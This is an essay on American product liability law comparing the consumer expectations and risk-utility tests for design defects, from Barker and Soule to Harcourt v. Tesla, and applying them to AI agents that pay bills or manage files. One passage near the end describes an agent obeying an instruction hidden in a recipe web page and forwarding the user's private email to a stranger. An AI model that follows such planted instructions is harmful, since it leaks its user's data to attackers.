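# User expectations or reasonable safety: the standard for judging AI agents

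## What do the two tests ask?

Product liability law determines when a company must pay for harm that its product caused. A knife can cut someone and a car can crash without being defective, so courts need a way to tell defective products from merely dangerous ones. American courts use two tests for defects in a product's design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which courts usually judge by comparing it with a safer design the maker could have chosen. Judges developed both tests in cases about cars, power tools and household goods. Legal scholars now propose applying them to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or paying bills, with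 little step-by-step direction.

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to pay the month's invoices, and the agent pays a forged one that bears a real supplier's name and a criminal's bank account number. The agent seems to fail the user expectations test, since people who hand over their bills expect the money to reach those they owe. It would still pass the reasonable safety test if the forgery would have fooled a careful bookkeeper and the only check sure to catch it was to phone every supplier every month, at a cost greater than the losses this would prevent.

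An agent can also meet users' expectations and still be less safe than it should be. Suppose everybody has heard that agents fall for forged invoices, so nobody expects better, but the developer could at little cost have made the agent ask before sending money to an account it had never paid.

An American jury reached different results on the same vehicle under the two tests. In 1986 Nancy Denny braked hard to avoid a deer, and her Ford Bronco II rolled over, as Flower recounts in the *Missouri Law Review*. According to the opinion in *Denny v. Ford Motor Co* (1995), the jury found that the Bronco was not "defective" under strict product liability. It also found that Ford had breached an implied warranty, the unspoken promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, and Denny won $1.2 million. Ausili (1999) explains in *Denny v. Ford* that New York law allows both findings because it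 judges a defect by consumer expectations in a warranty claim and by risk and utility in a strict liability claim.

### Fault and defect

Most lawsuits over accidental injury rest on negligence. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the damage. The duty is to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the defendant's position. Rothstein and Coleman (2022) point out in *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence* that this standard requires reasonable diligence in looking for hazards, which is often well short of the highest diligence possible.

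Under strict liability, the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect hurt her, but she need not prove that the maker was careless. A maker that took every possible care can still lose. This is not absolute liability, because the maker does not have to compensate everyone who is hurt using its product. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on what "defective" means.

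The difference between the tests can decide a case. In 2007 lightning punctured a thin steel gas pipe and set fire to a Pennsylvania family's home. A jury found the pipe's maker strictly liable but not negligent, and awarded about $959,000. Chief Justice Castille's opinion in *Tincher v. Omega Flex, Inc.* (2014) later overruled the precedent behind the jury's instructions on "defect" and sent the case back to the trial court.

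American law adopted strict liability slowly. For much of the nineteenth century, courts followed an English decision of 1842 and generally let people sue only a seller with whom they had a contract, a requirement called privity. Someone who bought a product from a shop usually could not sue its manufacturer. New York's highest court largely abandoned the requirement for negligence claims in 1916, in a case about a car with a defective wheel, but injured people still had to prove carelessness inside a company whose workings they had never seen. In a 1944 case about a waitress hurt when a Coca-Cola bottle broke in her hand, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should be liable even without negligence. He reasoned that they can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, and that they can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all their customers.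 His court adopted the rule in 1963, in a case about a power tool. Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements, included strict liability in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts. (A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract.) Almost every state followed within a few years.

Lawyers now sort defects into three kinds, a scheme that *Tribute to John Wade* traces to a 1973 article by Wade, a former dean of Vanderbilt's law school. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a missing screw or a hidden bubble in the steel. A design defect, such as the lack of a guard to keep a lawn mower from throwing stones, is in the plan itself, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger, or to tell them clearly enough. Rothstein and Coleman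 give an example from the Third Restatement, in which a floor adhesive carries a warning about flammable fumes but does not mention the pilot light on a gas stove.

The kind of defect matters because liability for manufacturing defects has stayed fully strict, while *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that liability for designs and warnings has drifted back towards negligence. Most AI failures seem to be design defects, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that scholars who would hold developers liable for their agents rely on defective design. In the invoice example, every customer runs the same system, and every copy is prone to the same mistake when the same email arrives, so the fault is in the design rather than in the user's copy.

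If a plaintiff could prove a manufacturing defect just by pointing out that no developer plans for its agent to pay forgers, any accident would count as one. The Texas Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Ford v. Ledesma*, a 2007 case about a pickup truck whose rear axle came loose, which is included in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. The court required proof of a specific deviation from the maker's specifications or planned output, and held that a malfunction alone does not prove a defect. The user could still bring a warning claim, arguing that the developer should have disclosed how easily the agent mistakes a forged invoice for a real one. All of this assumes that a court would treat the agent as a product, which is disputed.

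### What an ordinary consumer would expect

Section 402A makes a seller liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". William Prosser, the torts scholar who drafted it, explained the phrase in a note, comment i, which InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints. A product is unreasonably dangerous only if its danger goes "beyond that which would be contemplated by the ordinary consumer", who is assumed to know what the community commonly knows about such products. In Prosser's examples, good butter is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it clogs arteries, since people know that it does, but butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil is unreasonably dangerous.

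These examples reflect the history of section 402A, whose first draft, in 1961, covered only food. The Institute widened it to all products over the next three years. Contaminated butter has a manufacturing defect, and the test is easy to apply to it because everyone knows what uncontaminated butter is like. But as Clune (2024) observes in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, a jury cannot compare a badly designed product with other units from the same line, because the whole line has the flaw.

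The standard is objective. A jury considers what an ordinary consumer would expect, and the plaintiff's own beliefs usually do not matter. Experts' beliefs do not matter either. Masterman and Viscusi (2020), in *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects*, describe a California case in which an asbestos maker argued that scientists had been unsure whether asbestos caused cancer. It lost because the court considered only what ordinary users expected. Some courts do make an exception when the plaintiff knew more than an ordinary consumer. A Minnesota court rejected the claim of a mechanic who had hurt his knee on a spark plug that he had removed and replaced several times.

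The test draws on the law of warranty, which holds sellers to their promises. When Traynor's court adopted strict liability in 1963, it reasoned that a machine's presence on the market implied a representation "that it would safely do the jobs for which it was built". David Owen, a product liability scholar whom Castille quotes at length in *Tincher*, argues that a promise of safety has value because it lets buyers stop guarding themselves and attend to other things. Buyers pay for that freedom in the price, so a seller whose promise is false has taken their money and left them exposed. This reasoning suits AI agents rather well. An agent that pays bills is worth having largely because its user can stop reading the bills, so a user who has to check every payment has lost much of what she bought.

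The test has two well-known weaknesses. When a danger is obvious, consumers expect it, so the maker may escape liability even if it could easily have removed the danger. A Tennessee court ruled against a worker who injured his hand in a 200-ton metal press because the danger was obvious, although other courts treat obviousness as only one factor among several. When a danger is obscure, consumers may have no expectation at all, and this problem grows with the complexity of the product. Masterman and Viscusi also argue that hardly anyone buys a product expecting it to hurt them, so almost every accident defeats somebody's expectations, and the test includes no measure of how surprising the accident must be. In the invoice example, users expect the agent to pay the right people, but a jury could find that they expect it never to err or that they expect it to err about as often as a competent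 clerk, and that finding would decide the case.

Section 402A is also limited to "physical harm" to people and their property, and the user in the invoice example has lost only money. She would probably have to rely on contract or warranty instead. The example illustrates how the two questions differ, but it doesn't describe a claim that would succeed under section 402A.

### Whether a safer design was worth its cost

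The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (1998) replaced section 402A with a separate standard for each kind of defect. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and its omission "renders the product not reasonably safe". Consumer expectations are now one consideration in judging whether the alternative was reasonable, rather than a separate test.

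The plaintiff must therefore usually produce a better design, or at least show that one was feasible. In *Tincher*, the two sides argued over the design of a gas pipe, and neither needed to know what homeowners think about gas pipes and lightning. The family's experts compared the steel tubing, whose wall was a hundredth of an inch thick, with black iron pipe, whose wall was ten times thicker. They estimated that an electric arc was at least fifty thousand times more likely to pierce the tubing. The maker's experts answered that the tubing bends, resists corrosion and needs fewer joints that might leak, and that thickening the wall would eliminate those advantages.

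For the invoice agent, the natural candidate is a version that stops to ask for confirmation. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a similar general rule that an agent should describe what it is about to do and get the user's confirmation before any act that is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect third parties. Spending caps and previews of a planned action would serve the same purpose.

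Castille objected that requiring an alternative design could in effect exempt novel products from liability, because they may have no safer version. The Third Restatement allows some exceptions, for example where a design is "manifestly unreasonable" or where the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only because of a defect. Castille doubted that these exceptions went far enough, and Pennsylvania declined to adopt the section.

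Courts were weighing risk against utility well before 1998, often using seven factors from Wade's 1973 article. The table restates them and applies each to the invoice.

| Wade's factor | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| How useful the product is to its user and the public | The hours of clerical work that the agent saves |
| How likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would be | How often the agent pays forgeries, and how much money goes with them |
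| Whether a safer substitute would meet the same need | A bookkeeper, or a bank's own payment service |
| Whether the maker could remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive | A pause before the agent pays an unfamiliar account |
| Whether users could avoid the danger by taking care | Reading each invoice, which is the work the user handed over |
| Whether users would know of the danger, from common knowledge or from warnings | What people know about invoice fraud, and what the developer told them |
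| Whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or insurance | A small addition to every subscription |

Wade did not say how much weight each factor should get. Masterman and Viscusi complain that a jury faced with a very useful and very dangerous product has no way to tell how much usefulness makes up for how much danger, and that the factors overlap. Owen makes the more practical objection that several of the factors concern whether the product should be on the market at all, whereas most lawsuits concern one missing feature.

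For a single feature there is a tidier tool. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand had to decide a case about a barge that had sunk, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, and put the owner's duty into algebra. Let P be the probability that a barge breaks away from its moorings, L the loss if it does, and B the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent for leaving out the precautions if

B < P × L

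The right-hand side is the expected loss, the average loss if the developer takes no precaution. Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so the benefit of a precaution is the reduction in expected loss. If a check lowers the probability of a bad payment from P₀ to P₁, the developer should include it when B < (P₀ − P₁) × L. For AI systems, *Operational Agency* (2026) interprets B as the cost and effort of safeguards such as content filters, human oversight or a ban on launching certain sub-agents. In the invoice case, B must also include the time users spend answering questions about genuine bills. Querying every payment may therefore not be worth the interruptions, while querying only payments to new bank accounts could easily pass the test.

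Hand was writing about negligence, and many lawyers hold that risk-utility balancing is negligence under another name. Clune makes this criticism on behalf of injured consumers, who were supposed to be spared from proving fault but now face a similar burden. Rothstein and Coleman disagree, and describe five versions of the balance that would be stricter than negligence but short of absolute liability. The dispute is partly about what a court judges. In a negligence case it judges the maker's conduct, given what the maker should have known, while in a design case it can judge the product itself with hindsight. How much the two differ in practice depends on how much hindsight the court allows.

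### Who answers, and for what

Both tests apply to the businesses that supply an AI agent, not to the agent itself. Section 402A and its successor bind those in the business of selling or distributing products. For an AI agent, that means the developer, which builds the system, and in some cases the deployer, which uses it or offers it to others. In an example from Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, someone who sells a used car to a neighbour is liable only for negligence, while a car dealer faces the stricter rule. By the same logic, a firm that offers a bill-paying agent to its customers looks like a seller, but a firm that only uses one in its own accounts department does not. *Acting with AI* calls its proposal a "Reasonable Agent" standard, but people must decide to build the confirmations and spending caps it describes, so calling an agent's conduct unreasonable is a judgment on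 those decisions. How courts will make that judgment is far from settled, and *Agents of Chaos* finds no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents.

A standard of this kind also has two uses. After the money has gone, a court needs it to decide who bears the loss, in practice the user or the company, since the forger has usually vanished. Before anything has gone wrong, the developer's engineers need it to know what to aim for. The legal historian William Nelson, another of Castille's sources, insists that Hand's formula serves only the first purpose, determining when a business must compensate people and not whether it should go ahead. The Third Restatement takes nearly the opposite view of its own test and emphasizes giving makers an incentive to reach the best level of safety. The prospect of paying surely does affect design, because a company that expects to pay for leaving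 out a cheap check has a reason to put it in.

Still, the two uses can diverge, as the two versions of the invoice story show. When the forgery is too good for any worthwhile check to catch, the expectations test makes the developer pay. That may be a fair way to spread a loss, much as Traynor argued, but the engineers have nothing worth changing. The risk-utility test there leaves the whole loss with a user who did nothing wrong. When everyone expects agents to fall for forgeries and an inexpensive check would have stopped this one, the risk-utility test makes the developer compensate the user and leads it to build the check, while the expectations test does neither.

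## What happens when users cannot know how a complex product should perform?

In both versions of the invoice story, people knew what to expect of the agent, but owners of complicated machines often don't know what to expect of them. Hardly any driver could say how far a car's front wheel should move when another car hits it at an angle, so it makes little sense to ask a jury whether the wheel moved further than drivers expect. Since 1978, California's courts have kept both tests and argued about which accidents a jury may judge by what users expect.

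### Failing either test is enough

The starting point is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). In 1970, Ray Barker filled in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a kind of large forklift, at a building site. Barker, who had driven the loader only a few times, tried to lift a load of lumber to the second storey from ground that sloped in several directions. The load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away.

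Barker's experts faulted the loader for having no outriggers (arms that reach to the ground and steady it), no roll bar or seat belt that would have let him stay in the cab, and no automatic lock on the lever that kept the load level. The maker's experts answered each complaint, saying, for example, that outriggers would have turned the loader into a crane and that a seat belt would have slowed an operator who needed to get out. The judge told the jurors that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for the maker by ten votes to two.

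The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Tobriner worried that jurors would read the phrase as protecting any product that was no more dangerous than people expected, so that a bad reputation would shield the maker from liability. The court had already refused to shield a maker on that ground in a case about a power mower with an unguarded hole that any buyer could see. Tobriner therefore made the two tests alternatives, and in California a design that fails either one is defective. Meeting users' expectations is only a minimum, because a jury can still find a design defective if it decides, with hindsight, that the dangers outweigh the benefits.

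Tobriner also shifted the burden of proof. Under the second test, which California calls the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff has to prove only that the design caused her injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, because it knows far more than she does about what other designs would have cost. The Third Restatement does not shift the burden this way. General Motors later complained that California's rule forced it to prove that no safer design existed. The court replied that a maker need not have chosen the safest design, only one whose benefits outweigh its dangers.

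### What everyone knows about buses

In 1973 Florence Campbell, aged 62, was riding in the first forward-facing seat of a San Francisco bus when the driver turned sharply while speeding up. Passengers further back had a metal bar on the seat in front of them, but Campbell's seat faced the side of a bench. She reached out with both arms, found nothing to hold and landed on her hip on the far side of the bus. She sued General Motors, which had built the bus, and offered her own testimony and some photographs as evidence. The trial judge granted a nonsuit, which ends a case when the plaintiff's evidence could not support a verdict even if the jury believed all of it.

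In *Campbell v. General Motors Corp* (1982), the California Supreme Court revived Campbell's claim under both tests. Chief Justice Bird thought jurors could understand without an expert why a passenger wants something to hold when a bus turns a corner. Neither Campbell's own expectations nor the industry's would decide the matter. For a familiar product, Bird wrote, a plaintiff generally has to show how she used it, how the injury happened and which objective features of the product bear on its safety. Photographs provided the evidence of those features.

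Bird did not quite say what should happen with an unfamiliar product, and some lower courts took that as permission to use the expectations test. In a 1985 case, a worker was injured when a dockboard, a spring-loaded plate that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck, flew apart some hours after a forklift had struck it. The court let the jury use the test, reasoning that a juror who had never seen a dockboard could still think, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that". A year later, another court let surgeons testify about how long patients should expect breast implants to last. The patient had believed hers would last a lifetime, and she lost. By then it was unclear whose expectations the test measured.

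### Minimum safety expectations

In January 1984, a Datsun skidded into the path of Terri Soule's Camaro and struck it near the left front wheel. A bracket tore loose, the wheel collapsed backward, and the floor under the pedals crumpled. Soule broke both ankles, one so badly that a surgeon had to fuse the joint. Her experts blamed a weak weld and a frame that did not limit the wheel's movement, and preferred the Ford Mustang's design. General Motors' experts replied that the Mustang was not distinctly safer in every kind of crash, and that the collision would have broken her ankles anyway. The judge told the jury it could use either test, and it awarded Soule $1.65 million.

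The California Supreme Court's *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994) remains the governing decision. Justice Baxter held that a jury may use the expectations test only where the everyday experience of a product's users lets it conclude that the design violated the minimum safety expectations ordinary users share. As examples, he wrote that drivers expect a car not to explode while idling at a stoplight, not to suddenly lose its steering or brakes as it leaves the dealership, and not to roll over and catch fire in a collision at two miles per hour. Soule's case, by contrast, depended on how obscure parts behaved in a crash whose speed and angle were in dispute (estimates of the combined speed ran from 30 to 70 miles per hour), and ordinary drivers have no shared expectations about that.

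So the trial judge should not have mentioned expectations to the jury. Soule still kept her damages, because both sides had spent the trial on expert comparisons of risks and benefits, and Baxter saw no real chance that the jury had ignored those comparisons.

The choice of test also determines what expert evidence is allowed. Under the expectations test, the maker may not defend itself with experts who say the design was a sensible compromise. Experts may explain how the product failed, but they may not tell jurors what to expect of it. Baxter left room for experts to describe users' expectations when only a specialised group uses the product, since jurors may not know what that group expects.

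General Motors wanted the court to abolish the expectations test, calling it an "unworkable, amorphic, fleeting standard". It argued that consumers know little about how safe a complex product can be, and that the test lets a jury focus on one part and one accident when the designer had to consider every driver and every kind of crash. The Product Liability Advisory Council, which supported the company, proposed a single risk-benefit test aimed at "reasonable safety". Soule's lawyers wanted to keep the test and base it on a hypothetical consumer whom experts had fully informed about what to expect. Baxter rejected all these proposals. He wrote that consumers do have some legitimate expectations, but that the risk-benefit test works better where they need an expert to form one. Clune finds that about half of the other states have restricted or dropped the expectations test.

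### Three airbags

Airbags show how hard this line is to draw. People know what an airbag is for, but few have seen one inflate, and the inflation can cause injuries. Mudgett, writing in the 1990s, estimated that airbags killed one person for every thirty they saved, and that these deaths often happened in minor, low-speed collisions.

Mary Bresnahan ran into the back of another car at low speed in 1990. The airbag in her Chrysler threw her arm against the windshield and its pillar, breaking her elbow. Chrysler argued that airbags were too new for consumers to have expectations about them. The California Court of Appeal disagreed in *Bresnahan v. Chrysler Corp* (1995), describing airbags as highly publicised and "by now commonplace". Justice Fukuto thought it irrelevant that few drivers had experienced an airbag inflating, since the same is true of almost any unusual failure. He also did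 not let Chrysler argue that airbags do more good than harm in fast crashes, because that is a risk-benefit argument and no defence under the consumer expectations test.

Four years later, in *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999), a different panel of the same court, the California Court of Appeal, reached the opposite result. Norma Pruitt hit an oncoming car while turning left, and her airbag broke her jaw. Her doctors found that the jaw was already very weak, and the evidence conflicted on whether she would have been hurt anyway. The jury considered only the risk-benefit test and a claim about warnings, and found no defect. The court upheld the verdict and declined to follow *Bresnahan*. Justice Gilbert wrote that the inflation of an airbag is "quite fortunately" not part of the public's everyday experience, and that even Pruitt's own expert had described complex trade-offs in airbag design.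 He accepted that jurors could use expectations if an airbag went off for no apparent reason at 65 miles per hour.

In 1999, a Cadillac hit Lucille McCabe's Honda Civic, and her face struck the steering wheel because the airbag did not deploy. A Honda engineer calculated from photographs that the cars had met at 35 degrees, outside the 30-degree range the airbag was built for, and at an effective speed of about four miles per hour. Witnesses, including the Cadillac's driver, put its speed at 35 miles per hour or more, and McCabe said the crash was head-on. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2002), the California Court of Appeal sent the case back for trial. If McCabe's account was right, the airbag had not performed as Honda's manual described. The court treated the manual as evidence of what a reasonable consumer would expect, even though McCabe had not relied on it.

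Justice Perluss denied that the two earlier decisions conflicted. He wrote that both sides had been asking whether airbags in general suit the expectations test, when a court should look at the particular failure in its circumstances. That is good advice, but it does not really reconcile the decisions, because the plaintiffs, Bresnahan and Pruitt, both blamed airbags that had inflated in low-speed crashes. Gilbert also said outright that he thought *Bresnahan* was inconsistent with *Soule*.

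Fukuto seems right that rarity cannot be the difficulty, since nobody has everyday experience of cars exploding at stoplights either. Gilbert's point about trade-offs is stronger. A car's exploding does its owner no good, so a jury can condemn it without weighing benefits against the danger. An airbag may break a bone in a minor crash because its designers made it fast and forceful enough to save lives in serious ones. Drivers who have never thought about that choice can hardly have a settled expectation about how designers should make it.

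Later decisions have not made the line much clearer. California courts have let juries apply consumer expectations to a driver's seat that collapsed backwards in a collision, but not to a roof in a rollover. The judge first decides whether ordinary consumers could have minimum expectations about the failure. If the answer is unclear, the judge may leave that question to the jury too, according to the guidance in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*.

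### A rare reaction to a common drug

Very few people who take ibuprofen know how it could damage their skin. Christopher Trejo developed a rare and severe skin disease after taking Motrin, a brand of ibuprofen. In the California Court of Appeal case *Trejo v. Johnson*, he had sued the manufacturer and its parent company, Johnson & Johnson, arguing that they should have sold a related drug, dexibuprofen, instead. Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *Reversal of $48 Million Product Liability Verdict Required* (2017) reports that the jury found the design defective under the expectations test but not under the risk-benefit test. The jurors evidently thought that ibuprofen was worth its risks but that nobody expects it to cause such a disease.

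The appeal court threw out the verdict and rejected the design claim on two grounds, according to Justia's *Trejo v. Johnson & Johnson* (2017). Federal law overrode any claim that the companies should have sold a different drug, and in any case the expectations test did not apply, because the design raised questions of feasibility, risk and benefit beyond jurors' common knowledge. The lawyers Wilkov and Eggspuehler quote the passage that later courts have found most useful. If it were enough that a consumer did not expect the injury, the court wrote, the test would always apply and "every product would be found to have a design defect". Masterman and Viscusi make much the same complaint about the test as a whole, while the *Trejo* court used it as a reason to limit the test.

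### The toddler and the Tesla

The California Court of Appeal decided much of *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) on that passage. Mallory Harcourt bought a Tesla Model X on 23 December 2018, when she was eight and a half months pregnant. According to her lawyers, quoted in the Star's *Toddler was able to start ‘defective’ Tesla and crashed into pregnant mom* (2024), she believed Tesla's advertising, which called it the "safest SUV on the market". Four days after buying the car, she parked in her driveway and left her purse inside with the key fob in it. She opened a rear door to get the diaper bag and the driver's door to reach the garage door opener, left both open, and walked her two-and-a-half-year-old son to the garage to change his diaper. While setting up the changing pad, she noticed that he had gone and that the car was coming towards her. It pinned her against the wall, fracturing her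 leg and pelvis. Her daughter was born unharmed about a week later.

The car had no start button. When the key fob was inside, a driver only had to press the brake and move a stalk on the steering column, about the size of a windshield-wiper control, to put the car in gear. The data logs showed that the boy had pressed the brake, which closed the door, then shifted into drive, released the brake and pressed the accelerator. The car slowed itself twice on the way, partly because of a feature meant to limit acceleration towards obstacles, and hit Harcourt at six or seven miles per hour. Tesla offered an optional four-digit code that a driver had to enter before setting off. Harcourt had not read the manual and did not know about the code, but said she would have turned it on.

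Harcourt first sued on several grounds, including negligence, breach of warranty and misrepresentation. By the time of trial in 2024 she had dropped everything except strict liability for a design defect, which she chose to prove by consumer expectations alone. The appeal judges called this "somewhat surprising" and found no explanation in the record. One attraction was probably that, under *Soule*, a plaintiff who relies only on expectations can keep out the maker's evidence about risks and benefits. Harcourt got the trial judge to limit the evidence in this way, and Bresnahan's lawyers had tried the same thing against Chrysler.

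After Harcourt presented her evidence, the judge asked which objective feature of the car had been less safe than consumers expect. Her lawyer answered that the missing start button was a matter for the risk-benefit test, which they were not using, and that ordinary consumers expect that a two-year-old cannot start a car and drive it. The judge granted a nonsuit. He said Harcourt "may be right" that the car was defective, but held that she had not identified a feature that consumers have minimum expectations about, and that the car's safety system as a whole was too complicated for them to have any.

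Justice Bromberg and two colleagues affirmed the ruling in March 2026. They found that the accident did not resemble the cases in which courts had allowed the expectations test. The car had not malfunctioned in an extreme way, no safety device had failed, and Harcourt had not shown that the car lacked a familiar safeguard like Campbell's grab bar. She had testified that drivers normally have to press a button to start a car, but not that she thought of the button as a safety measure. Her lawyer conceded that the expectations test would not apply if a young teenager had started the car. Bromberg added that Harcourt herself had described the Model X as "not a normal car", so expectations about normal cars might not apply to it.

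The judges did not at first intend the opinion to serve as precedent. They ordered its publication on 1 April 2026 after requests from the Product Liability Advisory Council, which had asked for a single "reasonable safety" test in *Soule*, and from the law firm Horvitz & Levy. *The consumer expectations test does not apply to a toddler’s operation* (Axelrad, 2026) summarises the result on the firm's website. No later ruling in the case appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether Harcourt asked the state's Supreme Court to review the decision.

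### Is every injury unexpected?

Harcourt mainly argued that Americans reasonably expect that two-year-olds cannot set ordinary cars in motion by accident. "That may be true," Bromberg wrote, but it did not follow that the test applied. He repeated the reasoning from *Trejo* that if surprise were enough, every injury would prove a defect.

The argument works against a plaintiff whose only evidence is her own surprise. Suppose one in a million doses of a drug causes a terrible reaction. Each patient who suffers it is surprised, but if asked beforehand would probably have agreed that medicines occasionally cause such reactions. These patients are surprised by their own bad luck, and that isn't evidence of how good the drug is.

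Harcourt said that people believe, before any accident happens, that a family car should not let a toddler drive it. The belief that a car should not explode at a stoplight is similar, and *Soule* lets a jury act on it without further proof. The passage from *Trejo* deals only with surprise, which people can feel without having held a standard beforehand.

The opinion comes close to making a better argument for the result. People may predict that a toddler will not drive a car because toddlers are small and clumsy, without relying on the car to stop them. That belief would be about toddlers, and it would not help a jury decide what safeguards a car should have once somebody has left the key inside and the door open. The belief about stoplights, by contrast, is about cars. On this view, Harcourt lost because she could not identify any protection that drivers count on.

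Even so, the court demanded a lot of the plaintiff. It faulted her for not describing the start button as a safety measure, although under *Campbell* the plaintiff's own beliefs are irrelevant and jurors apply their own sense of what is safe. People rely on many things they have never thought of as safety measures. The remark that the Model X is not a normal car is also awkward, because a maker that removes a familiar control could then argue that its customers no longer know what to expect. And a court that looks for a matching earlier case will seldom find one for a new kind of product.

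### Which failures of an agent would anyone recognise?

The expectations test could still apply to AI agents, even though they are a new kind of product and their users know even less about how they work than drivers know about suspension. If a court treated an agent as a product and its user's loss as one that product liability covers, then under the California cases it would examine the particular failure, no matter how complicated the agent is.

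If a user asks an agent to rename a file and it erases the disk, that is about as close as software gets to a car exploding at a stoplight. The user would not have to show what happened inside the model. Under *Barker*, she could prove a defect from the circumstances even if nobody could identify the specific fault. The developer could not respond that agents with broad access to files save people more work than they destroy, because that is a risk-benefit defence, which *Soule* excludes. An agent that paid one electricity bill forty times, or sent a tax return to everyone in the address book when asked to print it, would be just as easy to judge, because no user benefits from an agent prone to these mistakes.

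A missing safeguard is a harder case, but it can qualify if the safeguard is familiar enough. Computers have long required people to confirm permanent deletions and kept discarded files in a bin for recovery. A user whose agent skipped both steps could argue that these safeguards are as familiar in computing as grab bars are elsewhere. After *Harcourt*, she would be wise to name them at trial and show that people understand them as protection. Her case would be stronger if the developer had promised in its help pages that the agent would ask before deleting anything, because *McCabe* treats such a document as evidence of ordinary expectations whether or not she read it. A general claim that the agent was the safest on the market would help her less, since it doesn't describe anything the agent should have done.

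The same loss can occur in circumstances where users don't know what to expect of the agent. Suppose the user had told the agent to clear out everything she no longer needed, and it deleted a folder of old photographs that she had not opened for nine years. Deciding how freely an agent should interpret such an instruction involves a trade-off between usefulness and caution that ordinary users have probably never considered. The forged invoice is a similar case, because users have no shared idea of how good a forgery an agent should catch.

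The choice of test will depend largely on how the lawyers describe the accident. An agent might look up a recipe on a web page where somebody has hidden an instruction to AI systems, and obey it by forwarding the user's private email to a stranger. The simple description is that the agent gave away her email when she asked for a recipe, which any juror would call unacceptable. A more detailed description is that a criminal exploited a weakness most users have never heard of, in which case deciding how well an agent should resist requires expert evidence. Harcourt's lawyers chose the simple description, but the judges insisted on a detailed one that listed the fob, the open door and each pedal in turn. A court that followed those judges would probably apply the risk-benefit test to the hidden instruction, while one that followed the dockboard case might not.

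When an agent is built for a profession, its users may well share firm expectations of it. Programmers, for example, may expect a coding agent told to work on a test copy of a database to leave the live one alone. Most jurors would not know this, but under the exception in *Soule* an expert could tell them what programmers actually expect, though not what programmers ought to expect.

Users whose complaints are too unfamiliar for the expectations test could still use the risk-benefit test, which is fairly favorable to them in California. In the invoice case, the user would have to show that the agent's design caused the payment. The developer would then have to prove that letting the agent pay unfamiliar accounts without asking did more good than harm, using cost and error figures that the user could not have compiled herself. Harcourt could have made Tesla prove the same about leaving out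 a start button, but she dropped her risk-benefit claim before trial.

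## How do other American courts choose between the tests?

Clune surveyed the fifty states and the District of Columbia in 2024 and found that, besides California, only Arizona, Colorado and Florida follow the rule in *Soule*. The largest group uses the risk-utility test alone. The table condenses her survey into seven rules.

| Rule | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-utility only, or a near equivalent | 21 | Alabama, Delaware, District of Columbia, Georgia, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Mississippi, Montana, New Hampshire, New Mexico, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina, Texas, West Virginia, Wisconsin |
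| Expectations only | 7 | Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Vermont |
| Expectations, with a required alternative design | 6 | Arkansas, Indiana, North Dakota, Utah, Virginia, Wyoming |
| Expectations, informed by risks and benefits where experience runs out | 2 | Connecticut, Oregon |
| Either test, as the plaintiff chooses | 7 | Alaska, Hawaii, New York, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Washington |
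| Either test, but expectations only where everyday experience is enough | 4 | Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida |
| Other mixtures | 4 | Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, New Jersey |

Seventeen of the 21 risk-utility jurisdictions make the plaintiff show a reasonable alternative design. When the Third Restatement appeared, only eight states had such a strict rule and 25 used some form of the expectations test, according to figures Clune takes from law professor John Vargo.

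In 2020, Masterman and Viscusi counted 15 states that used only expectations, 18 that used only risk-utility, nine that allowed either and eight that fit none of these categories. Little of the difference from Clune's count comes from changes in the law. Masterman and Viscusi listed Pennsylvania under risk-utility because of a 1997 federal decision, although *Tincher* had changed the state's law in 2014. They listed Wisconsin under expectations because of a 2001 decision that a statute has since displaced. They cite the same cases as Clune for Idaho (1987) and New Hampshire (2001) but classify both states the opposite way. States such as Indiana and Utah are hard to classify because judges there tell jurors to apply consumer expectations, but a plaintiff who can't show an alternative design may never reach a jury.

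If courts treat AI agents as products, a developer that sells the same agent nationwide will face all these rules. Carmakers have been in that position for decades. In 1980 a federal appeals court complained, in a passage that Clune quotes, that juries applying different states' laws were setting conflicting safety standards for the same cars.

### A rock in the road

States that use the expectations test must apply it to trucks as well as butter, and an Oregon case shows the difficulty. The plaintiff, Heaton, bought a Ford four-wheel-drive pickup in July 1963 and drove it about 7,000 miles, nearly all on paved roads. One day, at highway speed, it hit a rock five or six inches across. He drove about 35 miles farther before the truck left the road and tipped over. The rim of one wheel had separated from the central part that bolts to the vehicle, and only three of the twelve rivets that had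 joined them were found.

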